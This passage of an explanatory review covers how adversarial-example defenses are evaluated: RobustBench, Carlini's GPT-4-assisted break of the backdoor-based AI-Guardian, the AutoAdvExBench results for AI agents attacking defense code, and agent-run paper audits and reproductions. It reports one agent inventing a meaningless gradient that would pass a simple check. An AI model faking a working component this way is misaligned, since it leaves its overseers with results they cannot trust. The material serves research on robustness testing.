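The maintainers of RobustBench, the public ranking that Croce and colleagues run, do the final test instead of leaving it to the defender. Researchers submit their model's trained weights, and the maintainers run AutoAttack on the model with the same budget and test images as for every other entry, then publish the score. A companion library lets anyone download more than 80 of the models and attack them with a few lines of code.

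Sharing the weights prevents several of the mistakes described earlier. Researchers don't have to retrain a rival's defense, so a poor copy like DEEPSEC's version of PGD-based training can't make the original look weak. The maintainers' code handles the perturbation budget, the labels and the counting, and a bug in it would at least affect competing models alike.

The ranking also flags an entry as suspect if Square Attack succeeds on too many images that the gradient attacks missed, so readers as well as the tester see the warning. A separate column gives the best known robust accuracy, which is lower than the AutoAttack figure if someone has found a stronger attack. A score can therefore fall after publication, and readers see the correction next to the original claim, whereas Sabre's bibliography entry includes no such warning or correction.

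When AutoAttack was introduced, it lowered the measured robust accuracy of all but one of more than 50 defended models, often by over 10 points, as Talluri recounts. But evaluations that rely on the same attack also miss the same weaknesses. Talluri cites a later attack, built for models in which one part of the loss dominates the other, that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defenses. Another study in Talluri's review found that TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, can mask gradients at certain training settings.

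A bigger limit is that RobustBench excludes the kinds of defense that no standard attack can evaluate reliably. The rule is sensible, but it leaves out many of the designs that have failed most dramatically. The ranking has most improved the reliability of results for adversarial training and related defenses, where Carlini already thought most published figures were about right.

### The costs of release

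When many people reuse code, its mistakes spread. The four attack libraries that returned the last step instead of the best one passed that error on to everyone who used them. Correcting one line in shared code fixes all later tests that use it, but it doesn't correct the results in papers already published.

The released code may also differ from the code behind the paper. Researchers often clean up their programs before release and can introduce or remove a bug in the process. Sabre's repository also changed several times while Carlini was attacking it. Other people's rewrites can differ too, and AutoAdvExBench includes some defenses in both the authors' version and a third party's. Carlini and colleagues warn that breaking one of the benchmark's versions does not prove that the defense itself is broken, because they may have simplified it or chosen poor settings.

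Old code also stops working as the libraries it depends on change. In 2019, TensorFlow, a popular machine-learning library, replaced its first version with one that requires programs to be written differently. Olszewski and colleagues found that papers from as late as 2022 still relied on the old version, and they had to build it from source to run the papers' code. Defenses written for the old version become harder to check every year.

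Releasing code also puts researchers at a disadvantage. Critics mostly attack defenses they can run, so most defenses known to be broken come from researchers who released their code or sent it when asked. Those who withheld it escaped the same scrutiny, and nothing suggests that their tests were any better.

### AI-Guardian and the first AI assistant

Reading someone else's code is slow, and researchers increasingly use language models to do it. In an early demonstration in 2023, Carlini used OpenAI's GPT-4 to break AI-Guardian, a defense accepted that year by the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy.

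AI-Guardian plants a backdoor in its own model. The defender adds a secret pattern to every input, which makes the model output a scrambled label that the defender then translates back. An attacker who doesn't know the pattern should end up attacking the wrong behavior. Carlini recovered the secrets step by step and then attacked the whole defense with standard methods, reducing robust accuracy from a claimed 98% to 8%.

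GPT-4 wrote all of the attack code from Carlini's instructions, sometimes faster than he could have written it himself. The ideas were Carlini's, including the suspicion that the secret could be recovered, and the weakness was in the defense's design. The episode showed that a model could save an expert's time, but not that it could find a flaw unaided.

### AutoAdvExBench

AutoAdvExBench, published two years later, tested whether an agent could carry out the whole attack. The agent receives the defense's source code, a working way to run the defended model, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images. It must return 1,000 altered images within the budget. A defense counts as broken if its accuracy on those images is less than half its clean accuracy.

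One part of the benchmark contains 51 real implementations of defenses from 46 papers. The other contains 24 simplified ones from a self-study course that Carlini and Alexey Kurakin wrote in 2020, in which they made each defense as short and readable as they could.

General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defenses. Carlini and colleagues then built an agent that works in four stages, much as a human attacker would. It gets the model to run, makes its gradient usable, tries a single step of FGSM, and extends that to PGD. The table combines their first results, from March 2025, with those from the later conference version.

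| Agent | Simplified defenses broken | Real defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did almost as well as Opus 4 on the simplified code but less than half as well on the real code. A test using only simplified code would not have shown this difference. Messy code may not be the cause, though, because the two parts also contain different defenses. The course may also have been in the models' training data, since it had been public for years.

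Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defenses to run in the required form, made 22 of them differentiable, carried out a successful FGSM step on 13 and broke 11. It lost the most defenses at the first stage, which does not involve robustness. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for TensorFlow 1, because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. Excluding those, Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 11 of 35, or 31%.

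Some of the agents' mistakes were ones that human defenders also make. One agent wrapped a component that had no useful derivative and gave it an invented gradient, the sum of the input pixels. That gradient isn't zero, so it would pass a simple check, but it is unrelated to the model's answer. In other cases the gradient pointed away from any adversarial example, and the agent never worked out how to fix it.

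An agent's failure to break a defense doesn't show that the defense is robust. Before any attack, the real and simplified defenses together had an average accuracy of 85.8%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lowered the average for the defenses it attacked to 63.5%. Anyone who took 63.5% as a measure of robustness would have overrated many defenses that a person could break in an afternoon.

The attacks cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defense. Carlini and colleagues also posted the *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, a page of logs showing what each agent tried against each defense. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the success rates almost certainly understate what current agents could do.

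### Do agents find bugs or run known attacks?

By 2026, researchers were using agents for both, though mostly in separate experiments. To find bugs, Iversen and colleagues built AuditOwl, which produced the NeurIPS figures above. An agent reads a paper's code, compares it with the paper's claims, and points to the exact places where they disagree. A second pass then tries to refute each finding.

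The AuditOwl agent reported 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers with code, a median of seven per paper, and rated 388 of them high or medium severity. For about half of the findings, the agent wrote a small program that demonstrates the problem. Eleven machine-learning researchers examined 120 findings and judged two wrong and another ten trivial. Most findings were missing code or mismatches between paper and code, but the agent also found technical bugs and serious methodological flaws.

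These figures show that an auditor's complaints are usually justified, but not how many faults it misses, which a reader needs to know before trusting a clean report. The slides *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI* report that on another benchmark, SciCoQA, the best model found 46.7% of 92 real discrepancies between papers and their code.

SciCoQA also shows how narrow such a search can be. The instructions in *SciCoQA* (2026) tell the model to ignore mismatched settings such as the learning rate, and bugs that have nothing to do with what the paper describes. That keeps the list of findings short. For robustness tests it would discard a good deal of what matters, as the documented cases suggest:

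| Fault | Would comparing the paper with the code reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Sabre: a rounding step that the paper does not mention | Yes, if the search starts from the code |
| Mixup Inference: the attack averages images instead of gradients | Yes |
| EMPIR: the attack receives the predicted label | Probably |
| Sarkar and colleagues' defense: unfrozen batch normalization | Only if the auditor expects frozen layers |
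| Ensemble Diversity: ten attack steps | No, because the paper and the code agree |
| Four attack libraries: the last step returned | No, because the usual description of PGD agrees with the code |

An auditor who only checks that each claim in a paper has matching code will miss components the paper leaves out, such as Sabre's rounding step. *Dude* (2026) therefore adds a second search that starts from the code and looks for such components. It filters out those that have little to do with the paper's contribution. For example, code that stores numbers in 8 bits is essential in a paper about compressing models but trivial in one about a new network design. A rounding step in a defense against tiny changes to pixels should pass that filter easily.

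Other projects have agents rerun the experiments. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, a guide written for agents, instructs them to reproduce the major claims of papers from that conference and notes that many papers come without code. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that agents run by 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one false or disputed claim in 23%. It counted 266 papers, or 12%, as fully reproduced.

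Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, so a single agent's verdict on a paper is not yet reliable. The project also has the same weakness as artifact evaluation, because an agent that faithfully reproduces a robustness figure will also reproduce any bug behind it, unless it writes its own attack.

Attacking agents can have the same trouble. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Eniolade (2026) gave three models a written plan for testing medical prediction models, with four measurements described in pseudocode. The experiment cost $47 in total. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 earned perfect scores on all 18 of their runs, while the older GPT-4o did so on 11 of 18.

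A perfect score here means that the agent's numbers matched those of a reference solution. The plan's gradient attack takes a single FGSM step using the gradient of a substitute model, so it is a weak transfer attack, and the agents carried it out exactly as written. An agent that objected to the plan and used a stronger attack would have lost points.

The agents in *Claudini* were free to change the attack, and the algorithms they produced outperformed more than 30 existing ones. The paper proposes making this kind of automated search the minimum standard for testing a defense. That would catch many weak defenses with little effort, but the test is only as strong as the attack the agent finds. Whoever proposes the defense would still need to show that the agent's attack can find an adversarial example planted in that defense.
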